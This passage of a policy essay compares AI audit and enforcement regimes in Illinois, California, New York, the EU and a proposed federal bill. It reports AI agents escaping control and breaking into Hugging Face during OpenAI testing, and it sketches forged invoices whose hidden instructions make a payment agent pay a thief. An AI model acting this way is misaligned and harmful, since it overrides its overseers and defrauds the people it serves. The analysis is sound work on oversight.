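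Under Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance" with the law's section on frameworks (DLA Piper, 2026). The auditor reports whether the developer complied and makes recommendations. The results must become public within 30 days (Carahsoft, *Illinois SB 315*).

Because the law requires a framework to cover cybersecurity, an auditor could fault one that omits it, but it is much less clear that the auditor could fault one that covers it badly. Developers also have an incentive to make vague promises, because it is harder to show that a developer broke a promise to test "as appropriate" than a promise to run 500 tests with a stated pass mark.

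The law doesn't tie any audit to a release. If major models appear about 110 days apart, as Gomez and colleagues estimate, a developer could release three between annual audits. The law handles internal use better because the framework has to cover it, so the auditor can check whether the company followed its own rules for agents that only its staff use.

The first audits under the Illinois law may have little to examine. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the framework duty for large developers begins on the same day as the audit duty, a year after the law's disclosure-statement and whistleblower provisions. But the largest developers already have frameworks because California requires them, so an auditor hired in early 2028 could at least see how those had worked.

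A first violation can cost up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. Private parties can't sue under the law, so a hospital that lost money after a developer skipped its audit would have to rely on other laws.

### California and New York: publication without an audit

California's SB 53 places similar publication duties on developers above the same $500 million threshold, but it doesn't require anyone outside the company to check whether they follow their frameworks. Lawmakers removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million "to address opposition concerns", according to an analysis for a California Assembly committee.

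SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury, and the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody.

New York's RAISE Act was stricter before the state amended it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised the version that the legislature passed because it would have stopped companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the amended act with SB 53 among the laws that mainly require companies to assess risks and disclose how they manage them. Latham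 & Watkins found no equivalent of the Illinois audit in New York or California.

California has since begun to regulate AI auditors. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws that create a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports. These organisations are private bodies that assess AI systems under public supervision. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, the governor's office describes the laws as the country's first standards for independent AI audits.

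The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes a bill under which auditors would enrol with a state agency and meet minimum standards whenever they carry out an audit under another state law. The registry could improve audits, but lawmakers would still have to decide separately which companies need to be audited.

### The European Union: self-assessment, monitoring and outside tests

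The EU AI Act has two sets of rules that could affect an agent. One covers AI systems with high-risk uses, such as selecting job applicants. The other covers general-purpose models, including those that companies build agents on.

A provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment before selling it. The provider prepares technical documents, sets up a quality management system, and checks the product against requirements for risk management, data, logs, human oversight, accuracy and security. It then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. For most of the listed uses, the provider does all of this itself. An outside "notified body" takes part mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already need outside approval, including many medical devices.

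The Act's 2024 text also gives duties to the customer, which it calls the deployer. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the system appears to present a serious risk, the deployer must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. These duties closely match the checks in a deployment audit, but no auditor has to confirm that deployers perform them.

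After the sale, the provider must collect data on the system's performance under a written monitoring plan. It generally has 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The high-risk rules now start in December 2027 for the listed uses and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

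Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test such a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find suitable evaluators after a proper search. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it lets companies go without the outside test. A company can refuse to sign the code, but it must then show in another way that it complies with the Act.

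Outside testing in the EU therefore focuses mainly on the model, while providers mainly assess the finished product themselves. Breaking either set of rules can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with the higher figure as the limit for large companies.

### The FRONTIER Act: two kinds of audit

Congress has not passed a law requiring audits of AI developers, but Representative Jay Obernolte has proposed one in the U.S. House. His bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts companies by computing power, revenue and spending. The financial thresholds apply to the previous 36 months.

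| Company | Threshold | Outside examination |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained, or began training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | None, but it must publish a report on each new model |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Annual audit of compliance with its own framework |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | The annual audit, plus continuing assessment of whether its safeguards are adequate |

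The bill's spending test covers companies that Illinois's revenue threshold excludes. A developer that has spent $5 billion on training but earns only $100 million a year would need an annual audit under the bill, even though its revenue is far below the Illinois threshold. Neither measure would cover a laboratory with no revenue.

The official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the bill's thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If better methods let companies train equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

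#### The annual audit

The annual auditor would examine whether the company substantially followed its framework, explain any material departures and assess its internal controls. The company would have to provide the records, staff and systems that the auditor reasonably needs. It could require the auditor to work on its premises and could restrict note-taking.

Neither the company nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other. The company would still choose and pay the auditor, but the payment couldn't depend on the audit's result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy, with a reason for each redaction.

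To prevent empty frameworks, the bill would also require the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for them within 180 days of enactment. A compliance auditor could then check a company against more than its own promises. Whether this helps would depend on how specific the requirements were.

#### Licensed verification organisations

A very large developer would have to hire a federally licensed independent verification organisation for the adequacy assessment. An organisation applying for a licence would submit a plan describing its tests, its methods, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep up with new technology. It would also have to show that it is independent of the AI industry.

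The organisation would decide how often to report, but would have to do so at least every six months. Each report would go to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the organisation would have another seven to give its opinion on that response. If the organisation concluded that a model had changed so much that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have to report this within seven days.

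This work explicitly includes internal use, so a verification organisation at OpenAI could have examined the warnings before the attack on Hugging Face.

Under the bill, the developer would choose and pay the verification organisation, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. As a partial remedy, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, which is essentially a back-check, but the bill doesn't require any of these assessments.

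A verification organisation would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This gives the organisation good reason to look hard for faults, but also a reason to list every conceivable weakness, which could make the important ones harder to notice.

The bill would, however, protect these auditing organisations from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This protection might attract auditors to a market that has too few, but it would leave the loss of a licence as the main penalty for careless work.

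The standard is hard to apply. Safeguards would be acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A model with $100 billion in expected benefits and a 5% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage could arguably pass, because the expected damage is only $50 billion. Few auditors are qualified to estimate either number, and many people would reject that trade-off even if both estimates were right.

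#### What would happen after a bad report

A bad report from either examination wouldn't automatically stop a release. If a verification organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A first order could last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the danger continued.

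Failing to obtain an audit or give the required access could cost up to $1 million a day. Disobeying an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

The adequacy assessments would take time to begin. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, large developers would have to hire their first compliance auditors by 1 March 2028. If the government licensed the first suitable verification organisation in January 2028, very large developers would have until January 2029 to hire one.

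#### The effect on state laws

The bill would prevent states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reports. The Illinois audit falls within the second area. A court might have to decide whether an obligation that already existed counts as "new".

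Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes an earlier proposal, the Great American AI Act, as a bipartisan discussion draft that would override, for three years, state laws specifically regulating the development of AI models. Nobody had formally introduced the draft by December 2026. The FRONTIER Act would override fewer kinds of state law, but with no expiry date. If it hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when the next Congress begins, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

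### California's proposed ASSURE Act

On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act (AB 1), which would strengthen SB 53. According to her office's summary, *ASSURE Act* (2026), it is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack or any other incident in the past year was serious enough for SB 53 to require a report, so the public knows about recent losses of control largely because companies chose to disclose them.

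The bill would require developers to assess each frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and before releasing it. They would have 24 hours to report a critical incident, including the kinds of loss of control that occurred in 2026, and one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

Developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research would also have to accept embedded evaluators. The state would assign these evaluators, whereas Anthropic itself chose METR. The state would still need to rotate them so that they didn't grow too close to a developer's staff.

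The state's emergency office could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *RTFB* that the bill would lower the computing threshold for a frontier model to 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, and would count self-improving AI systems as a source of catastrophic risk.

A companion bill, SB 27, would make compute accounting compulsory by requiring developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide computing power among risk reduction, research and customers. Independent evaluators would have to verify the reports, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. The state could then limit the share that goes to research. Such limits would give developers a strong reason to label research as something else, so verification would matter more than it does for reports with no consequences.

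### Supporters and opponents

The Illinois law passed with support from both parties, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. Its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, described it as "putting responsible safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. The American Innovators Network and other critics expect the audit to favour large companies over startups. The law as written exempts companies earning less than $500 million a year from the audit, so this objection is weak, but startups may reasonably fear that lawmakers will lower the threshold later.

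Lawyers disagree about how consistent the state laws are. Levi and colleagues see a growing patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine calls the laws of California, New York and Illinois "substantially harmonized". The three states have similar publication duties, but only Illinois requires an audit. Since a developer can hardly follow its safety framework in Illinois and ignore it elsewhere, the Illinois audit may be enough to inform the other two states.

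Anthropic, a large service workers' union and groups worried about AI escaping human control supported SB 53, while the Chamber of Commerce and other business groups opposed it, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. Anthropic said it would prefer federal rules but that AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted a stronger law that would let agencies set and enforce safety standards, and it objected that SB 53 had no good way to keep up with new technology.

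The ASSURE Act's sponsors are California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and Secure AI Project. Bonta argues that state protections are needed to keep pace with AI. Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill, provided lawmakers fix its technical problems, and says that several OpenAI employees support it too. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hopes that Google will support it. These are personal views and don't indicate how the employees' companies will lobby.

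SB 27 is more divisive. Mowshowitz also supports it, but says it could seriously slow AI development and expects "some very good objections". One OpenAI employee who likes the ASSURE Act has mixed feelings about SB 27 because it might limit the share of computing power available for research. Mowshowitz also expects critics to say that both bills protect the leading laboratories from competition, and replies that the restrictions would apply only to those laboratories.

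The dispute over federal law is partly about who should act first. A national audit would spare companies from meeting different requirements in each state. But if Congress overrides the state laws before its own verification organisations are ready, the largest developers could temporarily face less outside scrutiny than Illinois would have required.

### Which stages the laws cover

The table shows the main duties at each stage. "Own plan" means that an auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework.

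| Stage | SB 53 | Illinois | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act (bill) | ASSURE Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Published plan | Annual audit of own plan | Developer's own assessment | Annual audit of own plan; adequacy assessment of the largest | Embedded evaluators |
| Internal use | Summaries to the state | Annual audit of own plan; summaries to the state | No separate audit | Same as training, plus summaries to the government | Risk assessment first; embedded evaluators |
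| Release | Public report | Public report | Outside tests of the most capable models under the code; mostly self-assessment of high-risk products | Public report | Risk assessment first; embedded evaluators |
| Deployment | None | None | Deployer duties for high-risk uses, without an audit | None | None |
| Operation | Incident reports | Incident reports within 72 hours | Provider's monitoring and incident reports | Incident reports within 72 hours; new assessment if an earlier finding fails | Incident reports within 24 hours |
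| Retirement | None | None | Records only | Records only | None |

The American laws and bills focus on the model developer and require almost no outside scrutiny once a customer connects an agent to its own systems. The EU assigns duties to that customer but mostly trusts it to perform them. None of these laws requires anyone to check that a retired agent's logins no longer work.

### The agent that no law reaches

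The invoice agent's small provider falls below every American threshold, and a merger with 20 similar companies wouldn't change that. None of these laws sets a threshold based on how much money an agent moves.

The provider would probably avoid the EU's rules for general-purpose models as well. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and building a scaffold uses almost none. The high-risk rules may not cover the agent either.

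The FRONTIER Act's definition of harm would exclude the agent even if the thresholds didn't. Under the bill, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The agent's 40 hospitals pay a total of €400 million a month, so an attacker who diverted every payment for a month would cause less damage than that. An auditor under the bill would therefore have no reason to ask about diverted invoices.

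If the model developer had to publish its audit report, the agent provider could learn whether the developer had followed its testing procedures. The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to tell companies that build on them about the models' capabilities and limits. But neither the report nor this information would show how the provider built the agent or how a hospital set it up.

The cost of audits and the shortage of auditors are good reasons to start with frontier developers, but weaker reasons to leave out agents whose failures could harm outsiders, such as patients who don't get their medicines because an agent failed to pay the supplier.

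States could fill much of the gap even if the FRONTIER Act passed. The Act would let them regulate organisations that use AI, provided they didn't impose duties on developers about how to train, test or release models. It would also let them set conditions for the AI that state governments buy. A state could therefore require an audit before any hospital lets an agent pay more than a set amount each month, or start with the hospitals it runs. The duty would depend on the agent's authority, and the hospital could buy only from providers willing to open their scaffolds to the auditor.

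## Making audit duties enforceable

A state that requires hospitals to have their payment agents audited must also deal with hospitals that skip the audit and providers that hide their logs. An audit duty is enforceable if it meets five conditions: companies can tell who has the duty, someone can detect a breach, an auditor can apply the standard, an authority has the power to act, and a company loses more from a breach than it gains. The table compares weak and strong rules for the invoice agent.

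| Condition | Weak rule | Stronger rule |
|---|---|---|
| Clear coverage | Hospitals must audit agents that play a "substantial role" in payments | Hospitals must audit any agent that can pay more than €100,000 a month |
| Detectable breach | The hospital keeps the report in its files | The hospital files the report in a public register, and banks tell the regulator which accounts agents can use |
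| Usable standard | The agent must be "reasonably secure" | The auditor runs the regulator's tests and applies its definitions of failure |
| Power to act | The regulator can make recommendations | The regulator can order the bank to suspend the agent's payment rights |
| Sufficient sanction | The fine is the same whatever the company gained | The fine rises with the gain and with the difficulty of detection |

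An audit rule can fail altogether if one condition for enforcing it is missing. For example, even a very large fine won't deter a hospital from skipping audits if the regulator doesn't know that the hospital uses an agent.

### When breaking the rule pays

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if:

*p* × *S* > *G*

Here *p* is the probability that the company suffers the sanction, *S* is the sanction's cost and *G* is the gain from the breach.

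Suppose a developer can earn an extra $50 million by releasing a model before the required audit, and the fine is $3 million. Even if the regulator is certain to catch the breach, the developer keeps $47 million. If the chance of being caught is only 20%, the expected fine falls to $600,000, and the fine itself would have to exceed $250 million to deter the developer.

The probability of detection depends on the kind of breach. With a public register and a due date, a regulator will notice almost every missing report, so a sanction a little above $50 million would be enough to deter that breach. If the regulator catches only one in ten falsified reports, the sanction for falsification would have to exceed $500 million. Back-checks make detection more likely, so the law can set a lower fine.

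Taking away the developer's profit from a violation isn't enough to deter it unless detection is certain. A developer with a 20% chance of losing its $50 million gain expects to keep $40 million on average. To make the violation unprofitable, the court or regulator has to add a penalty of more than $200 million, so that the developer stands to lose more than $250 million in total.

Very large fines can also encourage companies to hide their mistakes. The solution is to charge a lower fine to companies that report themselves. If the fine is $300 million and the chance of detection is 20%, hiding a breach costs $60 million on average. A $55 million fine for self-reported breaches would make reporting cheaper than hiding, while still exceeding the $50 million gained from the breach.

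The formula leaves out much of what motivates managers. Some obey the law because it is the law, and others break it because they will collect a bonus long before the company pays a fine. The formula is still a useful check on a bill, because if a penalty fails it, compliance depends entirely on the company's goodwill or its fear of bad publicity.

### Fines and other sanctions

| Sanction | When it works best | Main weakness |
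|---|---|---|
| Fine | The regulator can estimate the gain from a breach | A rich company may treat it as a business cost, and a poor one may be unable to pay |
| Blocked release | The company earns nothing until it complies | It doesn't stop the company from using the model internally |
| Court order | The company has to change a particular practice | A judge needs evidence and time |
| Loss of certification | Customers or banks insist on a certificate | It has little effect if nobody checks |
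| Liability | A victim can show what caused the loss | It does nothing about a skipped audit that hasn't yet led to harm |
| Procurement rule | Public bodies are important customers | The provider can sell to private buyers instead |
| Insurance condition | The provider can't do business without insurance | The insurer may overlook a late audit to keep a customer |

A law that imposes fines has to define what counts as one violation. Florida's June 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI over ChatGPT seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). At that maximum, a hospital that skipped an audit of its AI agent would owe $10,000 if the skipped audit counted as one violation, but $50 million if each of the 5,000 payments the agent handled in a month counted separately.

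Blocking a release costs larger companies more, without anyone having to calculate a fine. A ten-day block would cost a developer that expects to earn $2 billion a year from a model about $55 million, and a provider that expects €2 million a year about €55,000. A fine set as a share of turnover also rises with company size, but it can be too small for a small company with a powerful agent. If the fine were capped at 6% of turnover, the provider with €2 million in turnover, whose agent handles €4.8 billion a year, would pay at most €120,000.

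If an agent is already in use, the regulator could suspend its permission to pay suppliers without a clerk's approval. Suppliers would still receive their money, but the provider's product would lose much of its appeal.

Recent proposals differ on who should be able to stop a model. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares three of them. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft, would let attorneys general ask a court for an order. Anthropic's framework would let the government block or deter the deployment of a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, while OpenAI's blueprint would give the government only an advisory role. Fathom promotes private verification of AI and has an interest in the outcome, but its comparison shows that OpenAI's blueprint doesn't meet the fourth condition, because the government could only advise. Court orders offer companies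 more protection against a mistaken regulator, but a dangerous agent can do a lot of damage before a hearing. A suspension that a judge must soon confirm or lift would be a reasonable compromise.

Certificates are weaker on their own. In May 2026, Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in which companies can earn a mark of trust if independent experts confirm that their products meet the state's safety goals. A provider that lost the mark could keep selling its products. Losing it would harm the provider much more if public hospitals could buy only certified agents and insurers refused to cover uncertified ones.

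### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is an early test of compulsory AI audits. Since July 2023, the law has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group by dividing that group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.8. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination.

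For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students looked for these documents as job seekers might. They searched for them at 391 employers, randomly sampled from a list of 511, most of which had recently hired Cornell University graduates. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked employers what the students had missed.

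| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without jobs open there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

These figures don't show that 95% of employers broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might send notices only to people who apply, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. The law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties, and outsiders can't tell which duties each one has. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

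The law also gives employers a reason to keep bad results secret. It sets no minimum ratio, but a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone sue for discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. A discrimination case could cost an employer much more, so the employers with the worst results have the strongest reason to break the law.

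In a larger study, *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours over more than a year locating 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some employers or auditors had replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address, erasing the record a regulator would need to see whether a tool had improved.

Even a published ratio may be unreliable, because many applicants don't state their sex or race. In the example with a ratio of 0.8, if ten more women had left the question blank and the tool had rejected them all, the true ratio would be about 0.73. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that the city's rules largely leave the auditor or a standards body to decide how to gain access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

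The city's enforcement was also weak. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed it for July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city agency had examined 32 employers' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. The agency relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the agency.

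If all 17 problems were real violations, the agency caught about 6% of them. Even with the maximum penalty for a full year, an employer's expected fine would have been only about $32,000. The expected fine was probably lower for employers that published nothing, because the agency had no document to examine. The agency has since agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

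The law created work for auditors and made some information public, and one company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. But the law fell short on all five conditions. An AI agent law could avoid the worst of these failures by basing coverage on something a bank or regulator can verify, such as payment rights, and by requiring the auditor to send every report directly to a public register.

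### The EU's audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes it much clearer who is covered. The European Commission designates very large platforms and search engines, those that 10% of the EU's population use each month, and publishes their names. Each must hire an independent auditor at least once a year. In August 2026, the Commission added ChatGPT to the list as a search engine, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026). OpenAI must therefore have an annual audit in Europe, but the DSA focuses on risks such as illegal content and harm to children, not on what an agent does with its tools.

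The audits have found many breaches. In 2024, 18 of the 19 reports, all except Wikipedia's, contained at least one negative conclusion. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* explains that in 2025, auditors gave negative overall opinions to 19 of the 21 platforms that published reports. By contrast, KPMG (2026) calculates that the share of negative opinions fell from 11% to 6% between the two years. These figures are consistent if KPMG counted each legal duty separately, since a single failed duty makes the overall opinion negative. KPMG performs such audits, so it has an interest in presenting them as effective.

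A platform with a negative audit result must take corrective measures, publish a report on them and undergo another evaluation, according to *Doing Audits Right?* (2025). New York's law has no such step. A Commission official told MLex that auditors had done the first round of audits "diligently" and that many companies were already correcting themselves, but didn't rule out further action.

The audits were much less effective at judging whether platforms had reduced serious risks. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) found that in the first round, auditors mainly checked whether platforms had documented a process for assessing risks and linked each risk to a countermeasure. Only X received negative opinions on these duties. The Knight-Georgetown Institute criticised the first reports for giving too little detail about their data, measures and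 methods, and for largely leaving out how a platform's design contributes to risk. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) points out that some platforms had also set the benchmarks for their own compliance.

Such audits can miss problems like fraudulent advertising. In December 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) says that Meta had identified the risk, but that the risk remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual risk assessments. Meta can still contest the finding. Its auditor didn't give a negative opinion on these duties in 2024, although it may have given no opinion at all. Auditors declined to give an opinion four times for companies that the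 Commission was already investigating, so readers got no verdict on some of the platforms that most needed one. An AI law should require auditors to report the facts even during an investigation.

The Commission opened its investigation of Meta in April 2024 and reached its preliminary finding 32 months later. A provider that released a new version of its agent every month would have released about 32 versions in that time. Regulators of agents therefore need temporary measures, such as a lower payment limit, that they can impose within days while the full case continues.

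The DSA allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. Scott (2026), in *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*, puts total fines so far at €870 million, 86% of which were imposed on the Chinese companies AliExpress and Temu. The Commission carries out its own investigations, so the fines are weak evidence that the audits work, but they show that a regulator with its own investigators can act where auditors find little wrong.

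Publication under the Digital Services Act has also been more useful than in New York. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a searchable library of risk assessments, audits and follow-up reports that Tech Policy Press built for use with AI assistants. Researchers can compare companies and years in minutes, with page references to the originals. A register of agent audits could offer the same from the start.

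### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

A government can still sue after something goes wrong, even where no audit duty exists. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, four months after its agents broke into Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws, against unfair competition and public nuisances (activities that endanger the community). It argues that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and misled the public about its safeguards.

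California's complaint against OpenAI says the company admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published and to its stronger safeguards. The court has not yet ruled.

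The great advantage of general laws is that they already apply to every company. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes Bonta's comparison with other products: "Whether it's a car or a toy, the law is simple". A company can't escape these laws by falling below a computing threshold or by declaring that its product isn't an agent.

But the suit also shows why an audit duty would help. The judge has no agreed standard for a safe test environment, so the two sides will probably argue about what OpenAI should have done. The profits may be hard to calculate because OpenAI never meant to sell one of the two models it was testing. Part of the case depends on what the company promised in public. Like the Illinois audit, this gives developers a reason to promise less, and an audit duty with a fixed standard would remove that incentive. If an auditor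 had reported earlier losses of control to the state, the state could have asked for a court order before the attack.

### When an auditor is refused access

California's complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Unlike a state, which can ask a judge to enforce a subpoena, an auditor without legal powers can only complain or resign.

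An audit law should treat refusing to give an auditor evidence as a breach in itself, with a fine for each day the refusal continues. If a 60-day delay is worth $50 million to a developer, the daily fine has to exceed about $830,000. The FRONTIER Act's proposed maximum of $1 million a day would be enough in this case, but not for a company that gains twice as much from the same delay. Before release, it is simpler to bar the company from selling the agent until the auditor has seen the evidence.

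Some objections will be genuine, such as a company's fear for its trade secrets or its argument that the law forces it to speak. The AI company xAI raised both objections to a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Sokhansanj notes that OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs without suing, but that others could use xAI's constitutional arguments against future AI laws. In March 2026, a judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, partly because xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

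That ruling is encouraging for audit laws but doesn't settle the matter. Auditors need to see far more than a summary, although they can keep what they see confidential. The law could give a company five days to object to a particular request and a neutral expert ten days to decide, while the auditor continues with the rest of the audit.

### When the agent operates from abroad

Suppose the invoice agent's provider moves to a country that requires no audits. A regulator can still penalize the provider if it wants customers in the regulator's jurisdiction, as the DSA fines on Chinese companies show. The law could require foreign providers to appoint a local representative and pay a deposit that the regulator can draw on.

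If the provider has no local office or money, the audit duty has to fall on the hospital. New York City took this approach because it has authority over local employers but not over software companies elsewhere. But Wright and colleagues point out that employers and their auditors usually lack access to the software company's systems and training data. A hospital should therefore be allowed to connect the agent to its bank only if the contract gives the auditor that access. The bank can enforce this by refusing to activate the agent's login without a valid audit.

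This solution depends on having a local organisation to regulate. If someone uses a foreign agent at home to manage their own savings, there is no such organisation, and banks may not be able to tell the agent's payments from the customer's. Regulators could warn customers or ask banks to limit unusual transfers, but they would have little power to enforce an audit duty.

Foreign providers shouldn't need a new audit in every country. A regulator could accept an audit report from another country if it can see the full evidence and have the findings rechecked.

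### When the model's weights are public

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them. Thousands of people may have copies by the time an auditor discovers a fault, and fining the developer won't repair those copies. Requiring the developer to pass an audit is therefore effective only before publication, and the auditor should test the model as an attacker would use it, with its safeguards removed.

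Once a model's weights are public, the audit duties have to fall on whoever uses the model. If the invoice agent runs on public weights, the agent provider is responsible for the version it chose, and the hospital is responsible for the permissions it granted. Public weights are in some ways easier to audit than secret ones, because nobody can refuse the auditor access to them, and a fingerprint shows whether the provider has altered them.

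Someone who downloads a model's weights and runs it privately is almost impossible to audit. Lawmakers can still punish fraud or hacking, but they can't expect people planning those crimes to comply with an audit duty. This is a reason to require strict checks before the release of models with dangerous capabilities, but it hardly justifies exempting hospitals and other organisations that regulators can find.

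### When three companies blame one another

In a hypothetical case, hidden instructions in forged invoices make the agent send 60 payments of €4,900 to a thief, a total of €294,000. The model developer says the provider ignored its advice to filter incoming documents. The provider says the hospital switched off the step in which clerks approved payments. The hospital says the provider's sales staff told it that approvals were unnecessary.

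A regulator could spend years deciding who caused the loss, but it can act sooner if the law gives each party a duty that doesn't depend on the others. The developer must disclose known weaknesses, the provider must maintain the filter and the log, and the hospital must keep the approvals that the audit assumed. All three may have breached their duties, and the regulator can penalise any that did without first dividing responsibility for the €294,000 loss.

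Compensation needs a different rule, because an unpaid supplier shouldn't have to understand how an agent works. The supplier could claim from the hospital, which owes it the money anyway, and the hospital could then recover a share from the other two. If a company can't produce a record the law required it to keep, the court should presume that the record would have counted against it. The provider would then have reason to preserve its log, even when the log shows its filter failed.
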